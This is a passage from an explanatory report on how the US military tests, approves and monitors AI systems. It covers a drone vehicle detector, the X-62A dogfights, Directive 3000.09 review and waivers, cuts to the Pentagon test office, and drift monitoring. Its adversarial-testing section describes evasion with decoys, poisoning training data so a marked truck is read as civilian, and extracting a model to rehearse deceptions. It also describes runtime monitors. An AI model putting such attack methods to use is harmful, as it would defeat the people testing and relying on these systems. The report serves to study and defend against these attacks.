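| 4 | Grass | Dusk | 100 m | 30° | Moving |
| 5 | Grass | Overcast | 400 m | 90° | Under netting |
| 6 | Snow | Overcast | 250 m | 30° | Parked |
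| 7 | Desert | Overcast | 400 m | 30° | Moving |
| 8 | Grass | Noon | 250 m | 30° | Under netting |
| 9 | Snow | Overcast | 100 m | 60° | Under netting |
| 10 | Snow | Dusk | 250 m | 90° | Moving |
| 11 | Grass | Dusk | 400 m | 60° | Parked |

Snow occurs at dusk in trial 10 and with netting in trial 9, but no trial has snow, dusk and netting together. If the detector fails only when all three coincide, these trials will not reveal the failure. The 11 trials cover 110 of the 270 possible groups of three values, and covering all 270 would take at least 27 trials.

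Covering a pair of conditions also doesn't establish how well the detector performs under them. Suppose each trial includes 100 vehicles and the detector finds 60 in trial 10. Its recall in that trial is 60 per cent, with a margin of about 10 points either way. But every vehicle there was moving, and the drone was directly overhead at 250 metres. The testers cannot yet attribute the misses to snow at dusk, and would need to fly more trials that change one condition at a time.

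Pair coverage is one way to calculate the manual's measure of sufficiency, but it counts every pair equally, however common it is. A test without any snow would miss only 12 of the 90 pairs, giving 87 per cent coverage. On a northern front where four in five vehicles stand in snow, that test would leave out most of what the drone will see. Testers therefore also need a forecast of how often each condition will occur in the field.

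A deeper disagreement concerns how far any small set of trials can represent untested conditions. Conventional experimental designs estimate performance between the points tested. If the detector finds 95 per cent of vehicles from 100 metres and 85 per cent from 400, such a design would predict about 90 per cent from 250. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that these designs tend to make learned models look more predictable than they are, because the models' performance can change abruptly between tested points. CDAO's operational framework still recommends designed experiments, though it calls current methods insufficient for AI. The guidebook recommends using designed trials to measure average performance and a deliberate search to find the worst performance.

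In such a search, each result determines the next trial. A program might start with a picture that the detector barely gets right, lower the sun slightly, keep the change if the detector's confidence falls, and repeat until the detector fails. This can find failures in conditions between those of the 11 trials above. But the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the program chose trials to produce failures. Automated search tools also depend on an accredited simulation, since no unit could fly thousands of slightly different missions.

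Designers can also build the limits of the envelope into the system through runtime assurance. A monitor checks whether the current input or output looks too different from those the model learned from and, if so, hands control to a simpler, more dependable program. On the drone, it could remove the boxes and leave the soldier with plain video. Testers then have to check the monitor, the switch and the backup as well as the detector, and also the soldier, who may be tired or slow to notice that the boxes have gone.

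The detector only advises a soldier, but a drone that chose its own route would come under the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025, which covers systems that act physically without continuous human control. With no operator to correct mistakes, much of the responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester. The requirements for such systems are also often too vague to test. A tester cannot tell from "avoid obstacles" whether to include a telephone wire at dusk. To cover more of the range of operating conditions, the guidebook's methods include simulations that automatically vary their conditions and searches for the boundaries at which a system's behaviour changes.

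### Adding hardware and people

A detector that passes on stored photographs may still fail on a drone. CDAO's integration framework has testers examine the AI component alone, then connect it to the rest of the system in steps and test after each one. If recall drops when they add the radio link, they know to look for the problem there. They should also vary conditions that never appeared in the training data, because even a dirty lens or a new lightweight part can make an AI component less effective.

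The human-systems framework lists 13 things to examine, including whether users know the system's limits. It recommends testing the training on representative soldiers instead of engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews. It also treats trust as measurable, by comparing how much people rely on a system with how well it performs. Suppose 90 per cent of the detector's boxes are correct in desert and 50 per cent in snow. If soldiers accept 90 per cent of the boxes in both places, they trust it too much in snow. Patriot's testers could have used this kind of trial before 2003, when the Army assumed that operators would catch the computer's errors.

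CDAO found no ready-made measures of how well a system's explanations help its users, or of emergent behaviour (unexpected behaviour that arises when people and machines interact). For emergent behaviour, it suggests free play, in which crews and a mock enemy improvise instead of following a script. Free play is hard to repeat exactly, but it can produce interactions that the author of a script would not have thought to include.

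### Mixing live and simulated trials

Some situations are too dangerous, rare or expensive to stage, so testers combine three kinds of trial. In a live trial, real people operate real equipment. In a virtual trial, real people operate simulated equipment, and in a constructive trial, the people are simulated too. For the drone, the Army could fly a real aircraft over an empty range while a computer adds a column of 40 enemy tanks to its video. A soldier watching the video would report the column, and the testers would not need real tanks.

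The Department of Defense manual requires testers to combine live and simulated trials to explore failures and damaged states safely. How realistic the simulation should be depends on its purpose. A cheap version might feed pictures straight to the detector on a desktop computer. The most faithful version, according to the Department of Defense guidebook, runs the system's actual software in real time and feeds it the output of simulated sensors. To do this, the government has to buy the rights to the software and keep staff who know how to use it.

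A simulation needs its own verification and validation, followed by accreditation, in which an official accepts it for a particular purpose. The basic way to validate a simulation is to use it to predict the result of a real trial, run the trial and compare the two. Suppose the simulation predicts 80 per cent recall both in haze and at dusk, but live flights give 95 per cent in haze and 65 per cent at dusk. If the two conditions have equal weight, the predicted and live results both average 80 per cent, even though the simulation is wrong by 15 percentage points in each condition. Testers therefore need to compare results for each condition separately.

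Simulations are harder to validate for learned models, because these models may depend on details that people ignore. A simulated truck that looks perfect to an engineer may lack the faint sensor noise that a detector has learned to associate with real trucks. An image that arrives slightly early or late can also change what the system does. A simulation that the Pentagon has accepted for a conventional weapon will therefore probably need to be validated again before testers use it for AI.

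The greatest difficulty is that testers most want simulation where they have the fewest live results to check it against. The guidebook notes that validation cannot extend to regions with no live data if the system might behave very differently there. Testers could build several simulations, check the most detailed one against live trials, and use it to check the simpler, faster ones. This makes more use of the live results but does not add to them. DOT&E's annual report for 2024 similarly calls for live data to validate and update digital models. That year, CDAO considered simulation not yet ready for testing AI under realistic mission conditions.

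### The X-62A dogfights

The best-known military attempt to take AI from simulation into the air uses the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies in California. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft, so it is a useful stand-in for a future drone. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, used it in its Air Combat Evolution program.

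In August 2020, DARPA held a simulated contest in which software from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five. But the simulation gave the software exact information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft would have to get from imperfect sensors. Software agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. The program's manager, Ryan Hefron, said afterwards that the team had no major problems but saw some differences from the simulated results, as it had expected.

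DARPA announced in April 2024 that the team had made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, coming within about 2,000 feet of it. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but did not need to during the dogfights. DARPA did not say which side won.

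The 100,000 figure is a count of lines of code, not separate faults, and it is unclear how many changes corrected a mismatch with the simulation and how many added safety rules or new abilities. With that much code changed, the software in the last flight differed considerably from the software in the first, so the 21 flights were not 21 trials of one system. Even 21 perfect flights with unchanged software would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 13 per cent per flight.

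The flights are more impressive as evidence about method. The team could find a difference in the air, revise the software, check it again and fly within months, where a conventional program might have taken years. The flights also had a trained pilot on board as a backup, which an uncrewed aircraft in combat would not have.

The Pentagon's four datasets also leave open what would count as independent test data for the X-62A. Developers trained its agents largely by reinforcement learning, using simulated fights instead of a fixed collection of labelled examples, so testers had no such collection from which to hold some back. The nearest equivalent would be a second simulator, or a set of opponents and starting positions, that the developers had never used. The manual offers no procedure for this because it excludes reinforcement learning.

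### Testing against an enemy

To find out how a system copes with an enemy, testers need people to play the enemy. The Department of Defense manual requires live-fire testing of AI to cover evasion (attempts to deceive the system), data poisoning, interrogation and extraction.

Decoys are one way to test for evasion. Suppose testers put 50 real tanks and 50 inflatable ones on a range, and the detector marks 45 of the real tanks and 40 of the fakes. Its recall is still 90 per cent, but only 53 per cent of its alarms are correct. A test without decoys would not have revealed these false alarms. The people who build the decoys should be able to change them after each flight, as a real enemy would.

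In data poisoning, an enemy tampers with a model's training data. Someone who slips mislabelled pictures into a public photo collection might teach a detector to treat any truck with a certain marking as civilian. The detector could still do well on every ordinary test, because none of the test trucks would carry the marking. Testers are more likely to catch this if they know where each picture came from. The manual requires test strategies to include "data cards", which record how the developers collected, processed and protected their data.

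Interrogation means asking the system questions or feeding it inputs to learn how it responds. The Department of Defense guidebook describes extraction as an enemy using those responses to work out sensitive information about the system. An enemy who captures the drone could show it thousands of pictures, train a copy on its responses and rehearse deceptions against the copy. No monitor on board the drone could report these rehearsals, because they would involve only the copy.

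The results of hostile testing depend heavily on what the attacking team knows. A team with access to the model's weights will usually find weaknesses much faster than one that only watches the drone from the ground. Tests with full access are better for estimating how bad an attack could be, and tests with restricted access for estimating what a particular enemy could manage this year. A report that omits the level of access is hard to interpret, especially if the attackers failed, because they may have been unlucky or short of time.

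Mathematical proof can sometimes show more than test attacks can. The guidebook describes formal methods, which use logic and mathematics to establish whether a system has a stated property. In some cases they can set a provable limit on how bad a trained model's errors can be. For the detector, engineers might prove that no change in brightness below a certain amount alters its answer for a given picture. But the proof would cover only changes in brightness, so an enemy might still fool the detector with a tarpaulin.

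Most research on fooling AI has taken place on computers or in laboratories. In 2025 DARPA started a program called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to test such attacks on military equipment. It aims to build a "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. The methods include poisoning data, using physical patterns to confuse sensors, and stealing a model's workings. DARPA's description of SABER gives no success rates, so it does not show how often these attacks would work on a moving vehicle in dust or rain.

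## Who must approve a system in the United States, and on what evidence

For most American military AI, the program manager and the service buying the system decide whether the test results are good enough, much as they would for a truck or a radio. Three senior Pentagon officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for this review. The department issued the first version in November 2012 and the current one in January 2023.

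### Which weapons need senior review

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous if a soldier sends it against a column visible on the screen, but autonomous if the soldier sends it to find and attack any tank of a certain model in the valley.

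The Army's reconnaissance drone is unarmed, so the directive does not cover it. The directive also excludes mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. Suppose the Army now builds several armed versions of the drone.

| Version of the drone | Class under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Carries only a camera | Not covered | No |
| Fires a missile at a tank that a soldier has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
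| Shoots down drones attacking a crewed base, while a soldier watches and can stop it | Autonomous, but exempt as local defence | No |
| Searches a valley and attacks any tank it finds, while a soldier watches and can stop it | Autonomous | Yes |
| Does the same with nobody watching | Autonomous | Yes |

The local-defence exemption applies only to operator-supervised weapons that fire at equipment, not people. When they defend bases or crewed vehicles, the attack must also be urgent or involve more targets at once than people can handle. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Another covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which might include some kinds of jamming.

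A Patriot battery in automatic mode, guarding a base against missiles, would probably qualify for the local-defence exemption. The 2003 shootdowns predate the directive, but a similar weapon might well not need senior review today. The exemption has a sensible basis, since an incoming missile leaves little time for a human decision and destroying it harms nobody. But a radar can mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile, as Patriot did. Many weapons against small drones would presumably be exempt on the same grounds. Other approvals can still delay these weapons. In November 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued a memo to reform the lengthy processes for buying and fielding them (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

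The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the department intends a weapon to be used. The second and fifth drones in the table could run identical software if the Army fielded the second with orders that a soldier must always pick the target. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon outside its exemption without approval, but the software could still choose targets. Testers who tried only the permitted mode would not learn how the drone behaves if a wrong setting or a software fault let it choose its own targets.

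*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need an update because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would matter for software such as Maven. A program that recommends targets to an analyst can contribute to a mistaken strike, but under the current definitions it would probably never undergo senior review.

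The service running a program normally makes the first judgement about whether an exemption applies. Department guidance must require the program to document that judgement before formal development and again before fielding. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise on borderline cases, but only if the service asks. The directive does not require anyone outside the service to confirm that an exemption applies.

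### What the signatories must check

Formal development of a major program begins at Milestone B, the decision to start engineering the product in detail. Smaller programs reach the same stage after a preliminary design review. Research and early prototyping can therefore begin before any senior approval. The two senior reviews require different evidence.

| Matter | Before formal development | Before fielding |
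|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Trials have demonstrated this with the actual controls, training and doctrine |
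| Realistic testing | Plans exist | Testers have assessed the weapon, including against possible enemy action |
| Correcting faults | The design addresses likely failures | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough |
| Changes after fielding | No separate requirement | A monitoring regime is in place |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a further review |

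The Department of Defense directive requires testing to provide sufficient confidence that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A trial with the same ten inflatable tanks every day would hardly satisfy this, because the mock enemy would not adapt. Testers need not show that the weapon can defeat every imaginable countermeasure, only practicable ones, but somebody must still decide which countermeasures a future enemy could afford. If testers include only the decoys that an enemy already has, they may learn little about how the weapon would perform against newer ones.

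A weapon must also complete an attack within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. A commander might give the armed drone 20 minutes and a box five kilometres on each side. Such limits reduce distribution shift, because testers can find out what ground the box contains, and the light changes little in 20 minutes. But the drone has to detect when it has left the box. An enemy who jams satellite navigation could make it stray outside, and one who also jams the radio could cut it off from the operator. Testers would need to jam both at once and see whether the drone abandons the attack.

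The directive sets no minimum recall, number of trials or maximum failure rate. Testing must meet a "sufficient standard" that depends on how much harm a mistaken attack could do. The directive's definition of minimizing failures allows for some risk, since only a weapon that never fired could be certain never to attack the wrong target. Programs must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still performing the mission. Numerical limits would have to come from separate work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which the under secretary for research and engineering is assigned to oversee.

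The director of operational testing does not sign either approval. The director's office sits on the working group and must evaluate whether the weapons on its oversight list have met the testing standards, but the signatories can accept a weapon over its objections. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the standards for developmental testing, signs the first approval, and has also been in charge of CDAO since 2025. According to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, credited the merger with helping the office move much faster, while some analysts had warned that it could bury the Pentagon's AI work. An official responsible for both rapid adoption and test standards may have to choose between them. A different under secretary takes over at the fielding stage, which provides some check.

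### Waivers

In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the four officials who sign the approvals can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver can last. A waiver removes the senior approvals and the checks that go with them. A separate requirement to test the weapon under realistic conditions still applies, but no senior reviewer has to verify that the tests took place or that the results were good.

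Congress has since added some outside scrutiny. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or a directive that replaces it. The notice must describe the weapon, explain the reasons for the waiver and estimate how long it will last, but the secretary can put details in a classified annex. Because the notice comes after the decision, a weapon could be in combat for a month before the committees learn of the waiver.

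### "Ensure" and "sufficient confidence"

The 2012 directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated. The equivalent passage of the 2023 directive replaces "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence."

A critic can read this as a weaker duty than ensuring that a weapon works. A serious failure in ordinary field conditions is evidence that the department broke its own rule if that rule required testing to ensure the weapon worked. If testing need only provide sufficient confidence, the department can reply that its officials were confident at the time. The officials who want the weapon may also be the ones who decide how much confidence is sufficient.

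A tester can answer that trials never ensure that a system will work. Even after 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 1 per cent. A rule that demands certainty encourages people to sign statements they know they can't support. "Confidence" at least has a statistical meaning that others can check.

The Department of Defense directive does not require anyone to use that meaning, however. Suppose one program requires 95 per cent confidence that the armed drone attacks a civilian vehicle less than once in 100 attacks, which takes 299 trials without a mistake. Another accepts 80 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 20, which takes only 32. Both could say they had sufficient confidence. The newer wording describes more accurately what tests can deliver, but it gives programs a great deal of freedom because it doesn't state a confidence level or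 failure rate.

The textual change is also incomplete. The 2023 directive's section on testing still begins with the aim "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated and are robust enough to minimize failures, so a lawyer could argue that the old duty survives. Neither supporters nor critics thought the revision changed much overall. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official whose office led it, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive an inadequate response to the risks of such weapons, also found that it did not radically change the 2012 policy. Breaking Defense reported that the directive's flowchart and working group had turned a vague review into a procedure that programs could follow. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association took this as permission for project managers to go ahead.

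### Retesting learned software

After a weapon's first operational test, further changes must undergo appropriate testing to show that they have not degraded "critical safety features". Testers should use automated tools and simulation wherever feasible. They must also look for new "operating states", and the Pentagon test office can order more testing of each.

An operating state is "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". For the armed drone, the states might be searching, tracking, waiting for the operator, attacking and returning. A state transition matrix records how the drone can move between them. With five states, the matrix has 25 entries, one for each pair of starting and next states. One entry might show that the drone can't go directly from searching to attacking. If engineers change the matrix, the test office may require a new operational test of the whole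 weapon.

The matrix suits software written as a set of modes, because a tester can go through the 25 entries and try to force each forbidden transition. But if the contractor retrains the detector on 2,000 winter photographs, the drone may track and attack farm vehicles that it used to ignore, even though its five states and permitted transitions are unchanged. The matrix shows that the drone can go from tracking to attacking, but not which images will make it do so. Nobody could list those images, because even for a small colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 levels of each primary colour, the number of possible images has more than two million digits.

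The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reads the rule more broadly and says that machine learning, for example, can change an operating state and so require retesting. The definition may allow this, because a "vector reflecting the status of the system" could include the model's internal numbers. But then every round of training would create a new state, perhaps with hundreds of millions of changed values, and a tester would learn almost nothing from a matrix of transitions between such states.

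In practice, the directive's general sentence about any further change to the system is more useful, because it covers retraining however "state" is defined. Its weakness is that it focuses on critical safety features. A retrained detector whose recall in snow falls from 60 to 40 per cent could pass every safety check and still be much less use to the unit. The directive leaves the scope of such tests to the test office and the service.

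An approved weapon also loses its approval and needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials considered. This list fits the problems of learned software quite well. Moving the armed drone from desert to snow changes its environment, adding armed pickups changes its targets, and retraining may change its algorithm. But the directive doesn't define "substantially", and it refers to intended environments and expected countermeasures. If snow falls early or the enemy invents a decoy, the weapon faces conditions nobody intended or expected, and only monitoring after fielding can reveal the change.

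Testing must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms using new input data. This requirement addresses distribution shift. For example, a unit facing a new decoy needs a corrected detector soon. But a program that retrains every two weeks produces 26 versions a year. If each version needed about 300 trials to rule out a 1 per cent failure rate, testers would have to run about 7,800 trials a year. They could reuse evidence from earlier versions only for behaviours they knew had not changed.

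### How many weapons have gone through review

The Pentagon has published no figure. In September 2023 a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as sharing little about how it applies the directive. As of March 2026, senior officials had not confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

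Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has stopped bad weapons, approved everything or hardly ever taken place. A small number of reviews would not necessarily show that programs were evading the process, because the exemptions cover many of the weapons that armed forces commonly buy. Congress may know more, because a law passed for the 2025 budget year requires an annual report to its defence committees, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress later required those reports to cover legal reviews as well. The Pentagon has good reason to hide a weapon's weaknesses, but publishing only the number of approvals and refusals would reveal little about them.

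GAO reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon was building AI weapons and other projects that did not always closely follow its own AI guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The projects surveyed included weapons for target recognition and for seeing through camouflage. Directive 3000.09 requires signatories to check that an AI weapon is consistent with the department's responsible-AI strategy, so any senior review should identify such gaps, but a project that needs no senior review would not get that check.

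### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the secretary to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires an annual review to keep up with AI. No new version appears to have become public by early December 2026. A 2023 law requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days, so members of Congress could learn of a revision before the public does.

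The memorandum orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to update their buying processes so that they can adopt the most advanced models quickly. It also requires rigorous testing, and it defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Officials had 120 days to submit standard test methods for national-security AI and 90 days to produce a computing plan that should include an AI test range.

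Agencies must also make sure that no company can materially modify an AI system that missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a contractor could update the drone's detector without telling the Army, the old test results would apply to a model the unit no longer had, and the Army would not know to retest.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the schedule a week later in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid rewrite could compress testing and lead to attacks on American troops, allies or local civilians. The letter also notes that the United States depends on allies for bases and permission to fly over their territory, which a government might withdraw after an accident. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong people, even if this destroyed no American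 equipment. That is a good reason for the people who play the enemy in tests to try to cause mistaken attacks as well as missed targets.

CSIS notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Annual revision could help if the department uses it to replace rules that do not suit learned models, such as the one on operating states. It could equally let each new set of officials loosen requirements that are inconvenient for a program.

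Some members of Congress want to put the main rules into law, where a secretary could not change them alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished in June 2026, would codify senior review, set testing criteria and create a repository of failures and near misses (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon would have to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The House committee's version would leave more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft would also require the Pentagon test office, which had just lost most of its staff, to ensure that weapons function as anticipated, a requirement close to the 2012 wording.

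### Cuts to the Pentagon test office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to reduce its civilian workforce. The order cut its civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. A GAO table accounts for 89 of the original posts and shows a partial recovery by January 2026.

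| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Cyber assessment regained nearly all its posts, but the land-warfare group, which would probably handle any oversight of an Army drone, had about a quarter as many as before. The table does not show how many of those posts were filled or what the people in them knew about AI.

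The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to GAO. Breaking Defense instead reports that the list had 173 programs before Hegseth's order and that the office then removed 90. It may have mistaken the list's size after the removals for its size before them, since GAO's two figures differ by 92. The drop does not simply reflect lost scrutiny, because the services had cancelled some of the removed programs and merged others. The office removed the rest because it had decided that oversight was no longer necessary.

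However, the number of staff fell much faster than the number of programs. The office had about two programs for each civilian post in 2024, assuming it had as many posts then as in May 2025. With 173 programs, it had nearly six per post after the cuts and almost four in January 2026. Some posts are administrative, and the count excludes military staff, so these ratios show only the direction of the change. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, sometimes in kinds of warfare they did not know well. They thought weapons with undocumented operational shortfalls were now more likely to reach units. A halt in a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

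Hegseth estimated that the reorganization would save $300 million a year and argued that the office did redundant work that kept the department from deploying the best systems quickly. There is a reasonable case for this. The services run their own operational tests, and a second team in Washington that asks for more analysis can delay a useful weapon while soldiers rely on something worse. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Most of the savings would have to come from contractors, test support and other work rather than salaries, because $300 million spread over the 96 eliminated posts would be more than $3 million each.

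The critics' case rests on the director's independence from the services, which have reasons to want a weapon's tests to go well after spending years on it. For learned software, the outside reviewer would also be the most likely to ask whether the test pictures came from the same flights as the training pictures. Checking this takes time and expertise, and the remaining staff said they lacked both.

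GAO's evidence of harm comes largely from those staff, who have an interest in protecting their office. Its published summary names no weapon that reached troops with a fault that the larger office would have caught. However, a year is a short time for such a case to appear, and undocumented faults are hard to count. Hegseth's published reasons do not include a measurement of the delay the office had caused. The loss of capacity is well established, but its effect on weapons is still uncertain.

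The "middle tier of acquisition" lets a service prototype and field equipment quickly without the full process for major programs. Some of the test office's staff told GAO that services could use this route to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons whatever the purchasing route and whether or not the office oversees them. A service that took the faster route would still have to test its armed drone, but it might be the only judge of whether the testing was done properly. GAO suggested considering whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee middle-tier and classified programs. Liang reports that the Pentagon had already proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds in its 2026 budget request.

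### Faster adoption and the new command

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 may give testers more to cover. On 9 January he told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang. The AI company Anthropic then refused to remove contract terms that kept its models out of fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it. Although the requirement does not itself shorten any test, it removes vendor restrictions that sometimes keep models out of lawful but untested uses. Without those restrictions, the Pentagon's own testers have to find any problems, and the demand for rapid adoption leaves them less time to do so before the next model arrives.

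On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring together the services' scattered drone programs. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would have "service-like authorities" and practise what Hegseth called "warfighting acquisition". Operators would work directly with companies to make rapid, repeated changes, and front-line units would control more of the decisions and money. Three months earlier, Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

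The plan could improve testing by getting field data to engineers sooner. An engineer who works beside a unit learns within days that the enemy has changed its camouflage, while one who waits for a formal trial may learn a year later. Retraining Maven's algorithms for Ukraine showed the value of such data. But each round of retraining produces a new version of the model, and a commander under attack has little reason to wait for 300 trials before using a promising update. If the same organization requests, pays for, changes and uses the weapon, outsiders have no natural point at which to stop it.

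The existing rules would still apply, though they fit the new arrangement poorly. Directive 3000.09 binds every part of the department, and it counts a prototype as fielded when a unit puts it into operational use, as opposed to testing, exercises or experiments. A front-line unit therefore could not avoid senior review merely by calling an armed drone a prototype. If the unit used the drone in real operations but called them an experiment, it would be harder to tell whether the drone had been fielded. The directive also lists who must test weapons and submit them for approval, including the military departments and US Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment. It treats other combatant commands mainly as users. If the new command gets the power to buy weapons, a revised directive would need to make it responsible for testing them and submitting them for approval.

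The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operation and calls for talks with Congress about its purchasing powers by the end of 2026. Under the memo, if Congress does not pass legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Delegation would not remove the legal requirement that the Pentagon test office approve operational test plans for major programs. Cheap drones usually fall below the threshold for major programs, however, and Directive 3000.09 is department policy, which the secretary can rewrite.

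## Monitoring and retesting after fielding

Once a unit has the drone, testers no longer choose what its camera sees. The Department of Defense manual therefore requires operational testing to continue while units use a system and to keep pace with changes to the model. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a slide presentation, also warns that testing "cannot stop at deployment".

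In practice, monitoring and retesting form a loop. The drone records its camera footage and the detector's output. Analysts compare those records with the test data, and a large enough difference triggers an alert. Someone then restricts the detector's use, goes back to an older version or has the contractor retrain it, and testers check any new version before units get it.

### From recording to release

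The unit has to keep the pictures, the detector's answers, and a record of which model version produced those answers. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 pictures, so the unit will probably keep only a sample. If it keeps only pictures in which the detector drew a box, nobody can later check the other pictures for vehicles the detector missed. The manual does not list what to record, but it requires test plans to track changes through version numbers for data and models.

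A program's test strategy must also include a monitoring plan to identify changes in the design or environment that may require more testing. Testers must "enable timely detection of data drift", though the manual doesn't define "timely" or name a measure of drift. CDAO's shared tools include a library for measuring drift. Analysts should compare field pictures with the original test data, not with last week's pictures. If the share of snow pictures rises by two percentage points a week, each week's pictures look much like the previous week's, even after the share has gone from 10 to 30 per cent.

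The program manager decides in advance which events will trigger new tests. For the drone, these might be a drift index above a fixed level, a new camera, or a week in which soldiers reject more than a fifth of the detector's boxes. According to the manual, new sensors, data feeds and threats are likely to make some earlier measurements out of date. The manual mentions automated alerts and automatic disengagement, but sets no alarm level or response deadline.

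After an alert, an order to use the detector only over dry ground takes effect at once, but the unit may lose the detector where it is most needed. Going back to an earlier version is nearly as quick, and the manual tells testers to support this. That works if an update caused the problem, but probably won't help if snow did. Retraining could help, but it takes time and labelled winter pictures. The manual does not say who chooses the response, and a commander who needs the drone tonight may disagree with a tester who wants to ground it.

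A retrained detector then needs regression testing, which checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. Suppose testers run both versions on the same 1,000 vehicles, and the old one finds 915 and the new one 930. The new version may have found 35 vehicles that the old one missed, and missed 20 that the old one found. If all 20 are fuel trucks in the desert, the update leaves a unit still in the desert worse off. The testers also need new winter pictures for the independent test dataset. CDAO advises them to save data for future use because their first split between training and test data will almost certainly be wrong. An armed drone may also need a new senior review under Directive 3000.09.

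### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether new loan applicants resemble the people whose records went into a credit model. It works for pictures too. Analysts sort the test pictures and the field pictures into the same categories. If tᵢ is a category's share of the test and fᵢ is its share of the field, then

PSI = Σ (fᵢ − tᵢ) × ln(fᵢ ÷ tᵢ)

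where ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up the results for all categories. If a category's share rises, both factors are positive, and if it falls, both are negative. Every change therefore adds to the index, which is zero when the two mixes are identical.

Suppose snow pictures made up 10 per cent of the drone's test and now make up 30 per cent of what it sees.

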